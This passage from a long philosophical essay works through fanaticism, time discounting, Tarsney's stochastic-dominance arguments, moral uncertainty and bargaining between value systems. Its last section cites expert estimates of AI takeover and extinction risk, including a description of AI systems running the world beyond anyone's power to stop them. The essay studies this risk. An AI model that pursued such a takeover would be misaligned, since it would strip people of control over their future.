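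A constant 1% yearly risk of extinction would produce the same total, but survival work could lower that risk, which would make the future worth more.

How discounting affects the choice between S and V depends on how soon the best future becomes better than the modest one. Suppose the two are equally good at first, but after a delay the best future becomes 10,000 times as good per year and stays that way.

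| Delay in years | Value of the best future, in modest futures | Break-even leverage, k* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,700 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 70 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.00002 | 44,000 |

Under discounting, a project that gives people much better lives within a century keeps nearly all its advantage, while one whose benefits come only after space settlement may lose all of it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a delay of about 5,100 years cancels an advantage of 10²². At 0.1% a year, a delay of about 51,000 years does. Light takes around 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so even the lower rate makes benefits in other galaxies irrelevant.

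Discounting the future doesn't rule out fanaticism, however, because a tiny chance of enough happiness next year can still outweigh any sure good. Pascal's mugger can avoid most of the discount by promising the reward for tomorrow.

The case against pure time preference is that a date seems to have no moral importance of its own, since pain hurts as much in 2500 as it does now. Someone who applied a 1% annual rate in the year 26 would have had to consider one death that year worse than 400 million deaths today. Beckstead and Thomas also deny that the best kinds of lives lose value merely because people live them far away. At 1% a year, torture a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as torture today, so project P would be nearly worthless against distant threats.

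Defenders of discounting can reply that treating all times impartially would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If every future year counts equally and there may be billions of them, a slight permanent improvement could justify almost any sacrifice today. But a limit on how much people are morally required to sacrifice would prevent this without implying that later suffering is less bad.

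They can also appeal to partiality. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may do the same for itself and the next few. But such ties depend on relationships, and there is no reason for them to weaken by exactly 1% a year. Parents don't care less about a younger child just because that child will live further into the future. Partiality favours work against near-term extinction, since the people at risk include those alive now and their children. It also favours value-shaping work that would protect them from tyranny within their lifetimes.

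## Stochastic dominance

People who disagree about ceilings, thresholds and discount rates can still agree about some choices. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives a simple case with two tickets for one toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | $1 | $0 | 50% | 0% |
| Tails ticket | $0 | $2 | 50% | 50% |

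The Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, so neither ticket pays more in every case. But the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a higher chance of paying at least $2. The principle of stochastic dominance forbids choosing a dominated option.

The argument for the principle is that someone who cares only about money has no reason to prefer winning on heads to winning on tails. If the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead, her chances would be the same, and the ticket would pay at least as much as the Heads ticket however the coin landed.

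Fanatics and their opponents can both accept this principle, because they disagree about how much probability to give up for a larger prize, and choosing a dominant option gives up none. Maximising expected value satisfies the principle, as do tail discounting, Lara Buchak's theory of risk, and maximising any utility, bounded or unbounded, that always rises with value. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman replaced the first version of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose, largely because it let people choose dominated options. The main views that violate the principle are the cruder rules for ignoring small probabilities and the views on which a donor cares about the difference she makes herself.

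### The three futures on their own

To apply the principle to projects S and V, one needs only the chance of reaching each level of value.

| Level | With neither project | With project S | With project V |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least the modest future | 80% | 80% + d | 80% |
| The best future | 1% | 1% + d/80 | 1% + kd |

S always gives the higher chance of at least the modest future, so V never dominates S. S dominates V if it also gives at least as high a chance of the best future, which happens when k is at most 1/80. For any larger k, V gives the higher chance of the best future, so neither dominates. For example, if k is one half and d is 0.1 percentage points, S gives an 80.1% chance of at least the modest future, compared with 80% for V, while V gives a 1.05% chance of the best future, compared with 1.00125% for S.

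These verdicts don't depend on how good the modest future is. One prospect dominates another exactly when everyone whose utility rises with value expects more utility from it. The break-even leverage is at least 1/80 whatever utility u the modest future has, so everyone with such a utility function ranks S first when k is below 1/80. When k is above 1/80, V has higher expected utility if u is small enough, and S does if u is large enough.

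If the possible outcomes include a future worse than extinction, Project S slightly raises the chance of that future, so it no longer dominates doing nothing, or V for any value of k. Project P moves probability from the worst future to the modest one, so it still dominates doing nothing.

### Adding the rest of the universe

So far we have considered only the value of humanity's future. Someone who cares about the total value of the universe also faces background uncertainty, or uncertainty about value that her choice can't affect, such as the value of the lives of extinct animals or distant aliens. This uncertainty doesn't change the differences in value between her options, but it can make one option stochastically dominate another.

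*Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* compares making one person happy for certain with a 10% chance of making 20 people happy. Considered in isolation, neither option dominates the other. Now suppose that the number of happy people elsewhere is very uncertain. The sure option makes the difference to whether the total reaches 1,000 only if there are exactly 999 happy people elsewhere. The gamble, if it pays off, makes the difference if there are anywhere from 980 to 999.

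If each of those 20 numbers has the same small chance c, the sure option adds c to the chance of reaching 1,000, and the gamble adds 10% × 20c, or 2c. If the same holds for every other target, the gamble dominates. The gamble's expected value is also twice that of the sure option.

The same reasoning shows that the effect has a limit. Suppose the gamble instead offers a one-in-a-million chance of making 20 million people happy, which has an even higher expected value. It raises the chance of reaching any target by at most one in a million, because it succeeds only that often. If some background number has a chance of one in 1,000, the sure option raises the chance of reaching the target just above it by one in 1,000. The gamble then fails to dominate, and a larger prize wouldn't help.

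Tarsney proves both points in general. His first theorem implies that an option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it if the background distribution has heavy enough tails and is stretched widely enough. His second theorem implies that for any fixed background, there is a probability below which a long shot doesn't dominate a sure benefit, however large the prize.

Tarsney illustrates them by comparing doing nothing with a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving lives. The background follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls by a constant proportion with each equal step away from the peak. The first two rows of the table are his, and the other two apply his formula to a background 100 times as wide.

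| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | 95% range of background value, in lives | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±500 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | ±500 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | ±50,000 | 0.025% | 0.027% |
| 2 million | ±50,000 | 0.000025% | 0.003% |

Dominance and expected value require almost the same odds when the prize is small compared with the background, as in the first and third rows, but dominance requires far better odds when the prize is much larger. Raising the prize in the second row from 2,000 lives to a trillion would still leave the required chance at 0.30%.

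### A threshold for long shots

These results lead to a rule of thumb for comparing a long shot with a sure benefit. The interquartile range of the background is the width of its middle half, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The long shot can dominate only if

probability of success > sure benefit / interquartile range.

For common distributions, dividing the sure benefit by the interquartile range gives the threshold probability to within a factor of about two. If the sure benefit is ten lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 100 million. A long shot with a probability above the threshold will usually dominate the sure benefit if its prize is astronomical, and the prize's exact size hardly matters once it is much larger than the interquartile range.

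Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, applies this rule to a donor who can spend $3,500 on either vitamin A supplements or reducing existential risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving one life through the supplements costs roughly that much, so the sure benefit of the first option is one life.

Tarsney's conservative estimate starts from a forecasting study in which the median superforecaster gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and the median expert on the risks gave it 6%. He takes the lower figure and attributes a tenth of it to biotechnology. He then uses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that $250 billion could cut the biological risk by a relative 1%, which would lower the total probability of extinction by one in 100,000. His optimistic estimate comes from Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who thought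 that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point. Both calculations assume that every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount.

Survival alone might not lead to an astronomically good future. Tarsney thinks it too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1% chance of achieving most of its potential if it survives the century, so he divides both results by 100.

| | Conservative | Optimistic |
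|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk from $1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Cut in extinction risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance that the gift leads to a vast future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

The threshold depends on how uncertain the donor should be about the value of the rest of the universe. Tarsney considers only past life on Earth. More than 10²¹ vertebrates may have lived, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. He assumes that a typical vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human. His conclusions fit an interquartile range of about 10¹⁴ human lives, which puts the threshold at 10⁻¹⁴, between the two estimates. Even a 1% credence in Todd's figure gives a chance of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, above the threshold. Tarsney therefore thinks it very likely that the gift to reduce existential risk dominates the gift to public health.

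The margin is narrow, though, and the result depends heavily on animals. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney had argued only for a range of at least a billion lives, which is also roughly what uncertainty about past humans would justify. With that range the threshold is 10⁻⁹, and even the optimistic estimate is nearly 300 times too small. A larger donation wouldn't help, since ten times the money would save ten lives, which would also raise the threshold tenfold. Uncertainty about aliens could make the range much wider, but how much wider is hard to estimate.

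Even with the wider range, stochastic dominance does not require every sacrifice for survival. A healthy person always has a minute chance of carrying an unknown pathogen that could end humanity. If the future might contain enough lives, maximising expected value could require everyone to wear full protective equipment to work. The chance of preventing extinction this way is probably too small relative to the burden for the precaution to dominate, so people who reject fanaticism can refuse it.

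### Survival against better values

Tarsney's theorems extend to the choice between survival and value-shaping work, though he doesn't apply them to it. Let m be the value of the modest future, M the value of the best future, and X any target for the total value of the universe. Let a be the chance that background value falls short of X by m or less, and b the chance that it falls short by more than m but at most M.

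In the first case either good future is enough to reach the target, and in the second only the best future is. Project S therefore adds d × (a + b/80) to the chance of reaching X. Project V helps only in the second case, when it turns a modest future into the best one, so it adds kd × b. For V to dominate S, it must be true for every target that

(k − 1/80) × b ≥ a.

Making the best future better can increase b, but a + b can't exceed 1. If k is one half, V fails to dominate whenever a is above about 33% for some target, no matter how good the best future is. This happens when the modest future is worth at least as much as the whole spread of background value.

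The next table uses a Laplace distribution for the background and makes the best future 10,000 times as good as the modest one.

| Interquartile range of background value, in modest futures | Smallest k at which V dominates S |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 1 million | 0.0126 |

In the bottom row, the threshold is the same as the linear view's break-even leverage, as Tarsney's first theorem predicts. A cautious person who would otherwise rank S first must rank V first for almost any k above 0.0126. The same thing happened when a ceiling on utility applied to a whole universe full of other civilisations. In the top row, V would need impossibly high leverage to dominate, and S dominates only if k is about 1/80 or less. Between those values, stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice.

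Which row applies depends on how long the modest future lasts. If it contains only a hundred billion lives, a background range of 10¹⁴ lives is 1,000 times that number, and V dominates at any k above 0.014. But if the modest civilisation lasts for a billion years, with ten billion lives each century, it contains 10¹⁷ lives, and the same range is only a thousandth of that number. The range would then have to be about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ lives for V to dominate when k is one half.

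The donor with $3,500 faced a much easier test, because she gave up only one life. Someone who funds V instead of S gives up a chance of saving a whole civilisation. Making both projects smaller doesn't help, because d cancels. Dominance could therefore favour work on existential risk over public health while leaving the choice between S and V open. It settles that choice in favour of V only if the background is uncertain on the scale of entire civilisations. Uncertainty about aliens might be that large, but uncertainty about the Earth's past is not enough if the modest future lasts long.

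### When neither option dominates

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option that no other option dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd as a complete replacement for expected value and prefers to use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. Without background uncertainty, the proposal lets someone choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. A commenter on the layman's summary gives a case with losses, where losing 10 for certain doesn't dominate a 50% chance of losing 10²⁰, though the second option seems plainly unacceptable.

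Another comment on the summary shows that the proposal also permits choices that are worse for one person and better for nobody. In the version below, a coin toss determines how well off Ann and Ben are.

| | Heads | Tails | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Ann 1, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Option 2 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | Ann 0.5, Ben 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ben's prospects are the same under both options. Ann has a 50% chance of 1 under option 1 and a 50% chance of 0.5 under option 2, so option 1 is better for her. But option 2 guarantees a total of at least 0.5 and option 1 doesn't, so option 1 doesn't stochastically dominate option 2.

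Tarsney can answer that nobody chooses without background uncertainty. Option 1 has the higher expected total (1 against 0.75), so it dominates if the uncertainty about everyone else is wide enough. This answer doesn't help when the stakes exceed the background uncertainty, and those cases matter most for the long-run future. The objections apply only to dominance as a complete theory. In his later book, Tarsney uses dominance as a minimum requirement within his permissive view, and someone who maximises expected value or a bounded utility can also accept it as a minimum requirement.

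### Does value add up?

Tarsney assumes that the value of the universe is the sum of the values of its parts, with each part counting equally. Someone who also cares about keeping promises or about her own family can mostly accept his conclusions, as long as those concerns weigh little compared with the uncertainty about total value. Only a very strict view would treat an ordinary promise as worth a billion lives.

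The argument still applies if there is a ceiling on how good the whole universe can be, provided that more good lives always make the universe at least slightly better. The ceiling then leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, and dominance depends only on that order. Even someone who thinks the thousandth galaxy of happy people adds almost nothing must choose the option that is more likely to reach any given total.

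Suppose instead that each civilisation's value has a ceiling, with the modest future worth 0.8 and the best future 1, and that the values of separate civilisations add up. If background uncertainty is wide enough, S dominates V when k is clearly below 4.01, and V dominates S when k is clearly above it. Background uncertainty therefore doesn't always favour grand futures. It gives people a reason to maximise expected value on whichever measure adds up across the universe, but it doesn't determine whether that measure should count lives or limit the value of each civilisation.

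An infinite universe poses a harder problem, because if the background already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, there may be no totals to compare. Tarsney says little about this case, except that it threatens expected value theory at least as much as it threatens stochastic dominance.

### How heavy the tails must be

Wide uncertainty about background value does not guarantee that a gamble dominates. Suppose the choice is between one happy person for certain and a 10% chance of 20, and the target is so low that the universe would miss it only if things were extraordinarily bad. The sure option helps if background value is up to 1 below the target, while the gamble has a 10% chance of helping if it is up to 20 below. That wider range is enough for the gamble to dominate if each further one-unit step down is 8% less likely than the last, but not if each is 10% less likely. In a normal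 distribution, or bell curve, this percentage drop keeps growing further into the tail. However wide the curve, the sure option is therefore more likely to reach some extremely low target, so the gamble does not dominate.

Tarsney gives three reasons to expect heavier tails. One is that thin tails require strange confidence. Someone would have to think a total of minus 19 trillion is vastly more likely than minus 19 trillion and one, or think the same about some pair of numbers even further from zero, without any evidence that could distinguish them.

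Cosmology gives another reason to expect heavy tails. Measurements of the curvature of space can't distinguish a very large finite universe from an infinite one, so they provide little evidence about the relative likelihood of very large sizes. Under one starting assumption that cosmologists have proposed, the chance that the universe exceeds a given size falls only a hundredfold when that size grows a thousandfold. If larger universes contain proportionately more life, and that life could be good or bad on average, total value has heavy tails in both directions.

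Finally, someone who is unsure which distribution is right should average them, and the average has tails as heavy as the heaviest in the mixture. This makes heavy tails easy to justify, but it lets a small credence in one theory of the cosmos determine the result, which an opponent of fanaticism may dislike. Rejecting heavy tails wouldn't give her much of an argument for the sure option, though, because the gamble would still be more likely to reach any given target, except some extremely unlikely ones.

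The tails can also cause problems when they belong to the value of humanity's own future, which has no expected value in Wilkinson's model. Tarsney's theorems allow the background to have no expected value, but they assume that each option has finitely many possible effects of its own and that background value is independent of those effects. The second assumption may fail. If humanity could fill galaxies with excellent lives, other civilisations probably could too, so the best future may be most likely in universes that already contain much value. The formula for S and V would then need different values of a and b for each outcome.

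### Events that nobody here can affect

Most people will first object that distant galaxies should have no bearing on what we do here. Tarsney admits it sounds odd that the welfare of beings someone will never meet or influence can affect whether she must take a risk in a life-or-death situation. The objection resembles the complaint that ancient Egypt shouldn't affect anyone's decision to have a child.

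A commenter on the summary argues that people who add up value across individuals have less reason to do so if they follow Tarsney. Much of the appeal of adding up value comes from the idea that a choice should depend only on the people it affects, and following Tarsney means giving up that idea.

Tarsney replies that background uncertainty removes the main attraction of a sure benefit, which is that it seems to guarantee a good result. Someone who cares about the universe as a whole has no such guarantee, since the total may be terrible whatever she does. She might still want to avoid the worst totals, or to be sure of a decent one, but the dominant option gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any total she names as the sure benefit does.

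This reply works against someone who cares about the total, but not against a donor who wants her own gift to do some good, because saving one life for certain guarantees that whatever happens in other galaxies. It also fails against someone who cares specifically about human civilisation and wants it to survive even in a universe full of others. The value elsewhere isn't part of what she is trying to increase, so it can't make project V dominate project S.

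## Uncertainty about which theory is right

A donor may not know whether to care about the whole universe or only human civilisation, or whether utility has a ceiling in either case. If k is one half, project V is better under the linear view (k* of 0.0126), but project S is better under a low ceiling that gives the modest future a utility of 0.8 (k* of 4.01).

Many philosophers think someone unsure which moral theory is right should treat that uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. She scores each option by each theory's standards, multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, and picks the option with the highest total. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) illustrates this with a white lie. Suppose she has one third credence in Kant's ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, and two thirds credence in utilitarianism, on which telling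 the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. Telling the truth totals 4 and lying totals −32, so she tells the truth even though she thinks lying is probably right.

This seems sensible if much more is at stake on Kant's theory. But the sum assumes that a point on Kant's scale is worth the same as a point on the utilitarian one, and neither theory provides a way to convert between the two scales.

### Three views on one scale

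Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, each with a credence of one third.

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Modest future | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The modest future averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533. The break-even leverage is then

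k* = (79 × 0.533 + 1) / (80 × 0.467) ≈ 1.16,

so project S ranks first at equal leverage, but only narrowly.

Fixing extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 for every view is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 10,000 wouldn't change how that view ranks gambles, but would give it 10,000 times as much influence on the average. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several other ways to match the scales, and each gives a different modest future and a different k*.

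| What the three views share | Modest future, u | Break-even leverage, k* |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| Gap from the worst future to the best | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gap from the worst future to extinction | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Variance of the outcomes | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Values matched one pair of views at a time | 0.0003 | 0.013 |

Both methods that use the worst future scale down the ceiling-only view until it hardly counts, because that view assigns its worst future such a low value. The result is roughly the average of the other two views.

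Equalising the variance means rescaling each view's values so that every view has the same spread. The figure in the table uses the example's odds of 20%, 79% and 1%. On the linear view, 99% of the probability falls on outcomes worth almost nothing, so its values have a small spread and the method stretches them. Moving a 0.1% chance from the modest future to the worst one would lower k* from 0.45 to 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no principled way to choose the odds.

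The last method compares two views through a value they share. Misery adds up without limit on both the linear view and the ceiling-only view, so the worst future is presumably equally bad on both. Making those values equal requires multiplying the linear view's numbers by 10,000. The two bounded views differ only about bad outcomes, so good outcomes should have the same value on both. The modest future is then worth nearly the same on all three views (1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others), but the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and only 1 on the others. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* also compares theories through principles they share. This method works for views as similar as these three, but it's harder to see what Kant's ethics and utilitarianism could share.

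Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three methods because they make a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, this made the best future over a billion times better. Anyone who kept the value of that future fixed at 1 would have had to cut the linear view's weight in everyday choices, such as whether to save a life, to less than a billionth of what it was. It would be absurd for the linear view to lose nearly all its influence on these choices because the universe turned out to be larger, since it is the view on which size matters most.

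They find equal variance and pairwise matching more plausible. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones, so the linear view has more influence over choices between good futures. They draw no firm conclusion. One possible reply they mention is that a linear thinker who didn't yet know which world she lived in would want most of her influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours. If so, the linear view should have little influence here.

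The method can matter even more when the worst future is possible. Suppose a cautious policy has a 90% chance of the modest future and a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious policy scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction. Under pairwise matching, however, the ambitious policy is about ten times as good as the cautious one.

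### Fanaticism one level up

If the donor uses pairwise matching, a small credence in the linear view can determine her choice. In the next table, the rest of her credence goes to a view with a low ceiling.

| Credence in the linear view | k* with extinction and best fixed | k* with pairwise matching |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.021 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.091 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 0.68 |

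Suppose that, on the linear view, the best future is 10²⁰ times as good as the modest one. With pairwise matching, even a one-in-a-trillion credence in the linear view then lowers k* to 0.0125. Someone with that credence acts as though value had no ceiling, although she is almost certain that it has one.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on any one method. Suppose that she maximises expected utility, as would a follower of each theory she finds possible, and that she prefers one option to another whenever it is at least as good on every theory and better on some. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights. If one theory's utility has no upper bound, neither does the sum, except in special cases where theories cancel out, so she is a fanatic. A small weight only means that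 the prize has to be larger. In practice the weight still matters, because the best feasible future has limited value. With 1% credence in the linear view and the value of the best future fixed at 1, she is a fanatic in principle but still ranks project S first unless k is above 3.8.

Baker argues that a decision-maker can't escape fanaticism by insisting that every reasonable theory puts an upper limit on value, since total utilitarianism is reasonable and has no such limit. There may also be amplified versions of a theory, on which everything matters a million times as much as it does on the original. An amplified theory gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons, so the usual moral arguments can't rule it out. Sceptics answer that two theories with identical verdicts are the same theory.

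The equal-variance method aims to give equally credible theories equal influence, which stops extreme theories from dominating the decision. Baker objects that equal influence also ignores real differences in what is at stake. Someone might find two views equally credible: the philosopher Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor, and Dudeism, a religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises everyone to take it easy. Giving these views equal influence would mean giving relaxation as much weight as saving lives.

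She could also follow the theory she finds most likely. If she has 40% credence in the linear view and divides the other 60% equally among ceilings of twelve different heights, she would then follow the linear view even though she thinks it is probably false. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this rule can also recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory she finds credible. Equal variance and other methods that avoid comparing theories directly have the same fault.

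### Splitting the money and bargaining

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start from the idea that a donor morally torn between two charities should give to both. If she has 10% credence in the linear view and 90% in a low ceiling, and k is one half, 10% of her money goes to project V and 90% to project S. Some large donors do something similar. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for example, has divided its money among several "worldviews".

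Strictly splitting resources between moral theories can be wasteful. In one example, a donor is undecided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If she split her money evenly between the theories, half would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and their effects would cancel out. Buying malaria nets is good on both theories, so she should spend all her money on nets.

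Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine that each theory has a delegate who owns a share of the money and can make deals. The delegates pick the available deal with the highest product of gains, where each gain is the improvement over simple splitting by that delegate's own standards. Suppose the donor divides her credence equally between the linear view and a low ceiling, and that a project C achieves 70% of the effects of both S and V for the price of one. The table shows the gains in expected utility, in millionths, when d is 0.1 percentage points and k is one half.

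| Use of the money | Linear view | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All to S | 13 | 803 |
| All to V | 500 | 100 |
| Half to each | 256 | 451 |
| All to C | 359 | 632 |

Both delegates prefer C to splitting the money, and no mixture of the three projects gives a higher product of gains. Multiplying every number in one column by a trillion would multiply every product by a trillion, so the choice would stay the same. Bargaining therefore works without a common scale, and a theory gets no extra influence from enormous stakes.

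But the result can depend on which choices the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine Jenny, who is torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the delegates bargain over both choices at once, each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and she flips a coin for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should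 consider together all the choices she can decide together, which here includes both.

The bargaining rule Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine rates dividing a budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide where the whole budget goes as equally good. They doubt that donors who like to divide their money would be just as happy with the coin. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging works better.

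### Trade between groups

Real groups with different values can make deals too. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people hold something like the low-ceiling view, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would then have a nearly perfect future by its own standards.

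The gains are large because the groups want such different amounts. Suppose that without a deal they would compete for all 20 billion reachable galaxies at even odds, and the loser would get nothing it values. Each group's expected utility would be about 0.5. With the deal, the bounded group gets at least 0.8 for certain, and the linear group gives up only one 20-billionth of the best future. The linear group doesn't need much power to make such a deal, just as a collector doesn't need much of the world's wealth to buy most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar. In return for distant galaxies, it could offer things the majority wants more, such as resources closer to home, earlier benefits or protection against risk.

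Two groups with different linear views have much less to trade, because both want nearly everything. They might find a use of resources that serves both, such as creating minds that are both blissful and wise. But if each has a very specific idea of the best use of matter, a compromise may do little more than divide the galaxies between them. Trade is therefore more useful for protecting bounded values from linear ones than for reconciling linear values with one another.

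### Threats and other obstacles

A deal needs at least two parties with something to offer. If a small group seizes power, it may include nobody who holds one of the views, and it has little reason to bargain with those who do. Majority rule can block trade too, if voters ban something they care little about but a minority values highly. Trade may also get harder over time, because people who want a comfortable life may give up a claim to distant galaxies for little in return now, but may want ever more for themselves once they are very rich.

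Threats are more dangerous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Even if he pays and no animal suffers, he has less left for what he values. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

If people carry out threats, even a small share of resources can ruin the future. Suppose 1% of resources goes to making the worst possible things and 99% to making the best. If good and bad count equally, the future loses only 2% of its potential value. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Bounded views can be especially vulnerable, because if goods and bads have separate ceilings, more happy galaxies can't make up for the misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and negotiation easy,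 but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

### Keeping several views in play

If the donor is also unsure which values AI systems should have, trade gives her a reason not to choose a single moral view for them. If AI systems pursued only a linear view, leaving one galaxy for a common-sense utopia would lose almost no value by linear standards and add at least 0.8 by bounded ones. If they instead built only that utopia, opening the other galaxies to people with linear values would add almost the whole value of the best future by linear standards and take nothing from the utopia.

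This fits an aim MacAskill calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards the best futures without having settled in advance what they are. He suggests that in such a state existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. Both views gain from this, so the donor can see its appeal without fixing an exchange rate between theories, but she still needs one to decide how much chance of survival to give up for it. Sharing power also gives more groups the ability to make threats, which could leave both views worse off if nothing prevents them.

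## What AI projects can change

Ranking most pairs of real projects requires an estimate of k, the relative leverage of value-shaping work, under any moral theory or bargain between theories. That estimate depends on how likely catastrophe is and on whether anyone can give AI systems good values that last.

### How high the risk is

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on AI safety. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Hubinger was worried about future superintelligence, but Gaydio reported that he called the risk from present models low.

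Paul Christiano, who devised the paradox of the lottery better than itself, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he compared the odds to a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%.

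Broader groups give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. An older survey of AI researchers, cited in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), found a median of about 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction.

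These figures are for different events, and none exactly matches the risk that project S reduces. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive, and a takeover might too. MacAskill, replying to a post about extinction, estimated a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, that humans would survive past 2100 after losing control to AI. Sustaining all of present civilisation would take about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result.

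MacAskill also estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. In *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of failing to survive at close to 20%, because there he includes AI takeovers that leave a future of almost no value. Nearly all the difference between the two figures comes from a judgment about what AI systems would do with the universe.

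The level of risk affects k. Suppose project S removes 0.5% of whatever risk there is, and project V turns one in 1,600 surviving worlds from modest to best. At a 20% risk, these are the projects used so far, and k is one half. At a lower risk, k is higher because S has less risk to remove and V has more surviving worlds to improve.

| Risk of extinction or a worthless takeover | k | First on the linear view (k* = 0.0126) | First with a low ceiling (k* = 4.01) |
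|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.4 | V | V |
| 2% | 6.1 | V | V |
| 5% | 2.4 | V | S |
| 20% | 0.5 | V | S |
| 50% | 0.13 | V | S |
| 95% | 0.007 | S | S |

With a low ceiling on utility, the ranking changes at a risk of about 3%, which is within the range of current estimates. On the linear view, the ranking changes only at about 91%. Disagreement about the level of risk therefore matters a great deal to someone with bounded utility, but it hardly matters to someone with a linear view unless she thinks disaster is almost certain.

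Taking a 10% risk of extinction seriously doesn't require fanaticism, because a government that could cut the risk to 9% would have a one in 100 chance of saving everyone. But on the proportional estimate used earlier for AI safety donations, $10,000 would lower a 10% risk by only about one in 100 million. The arguments about small probabilities therefore still apply to a donor who considers her gift separately from everyone else's.

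### Choosing an AI system's values

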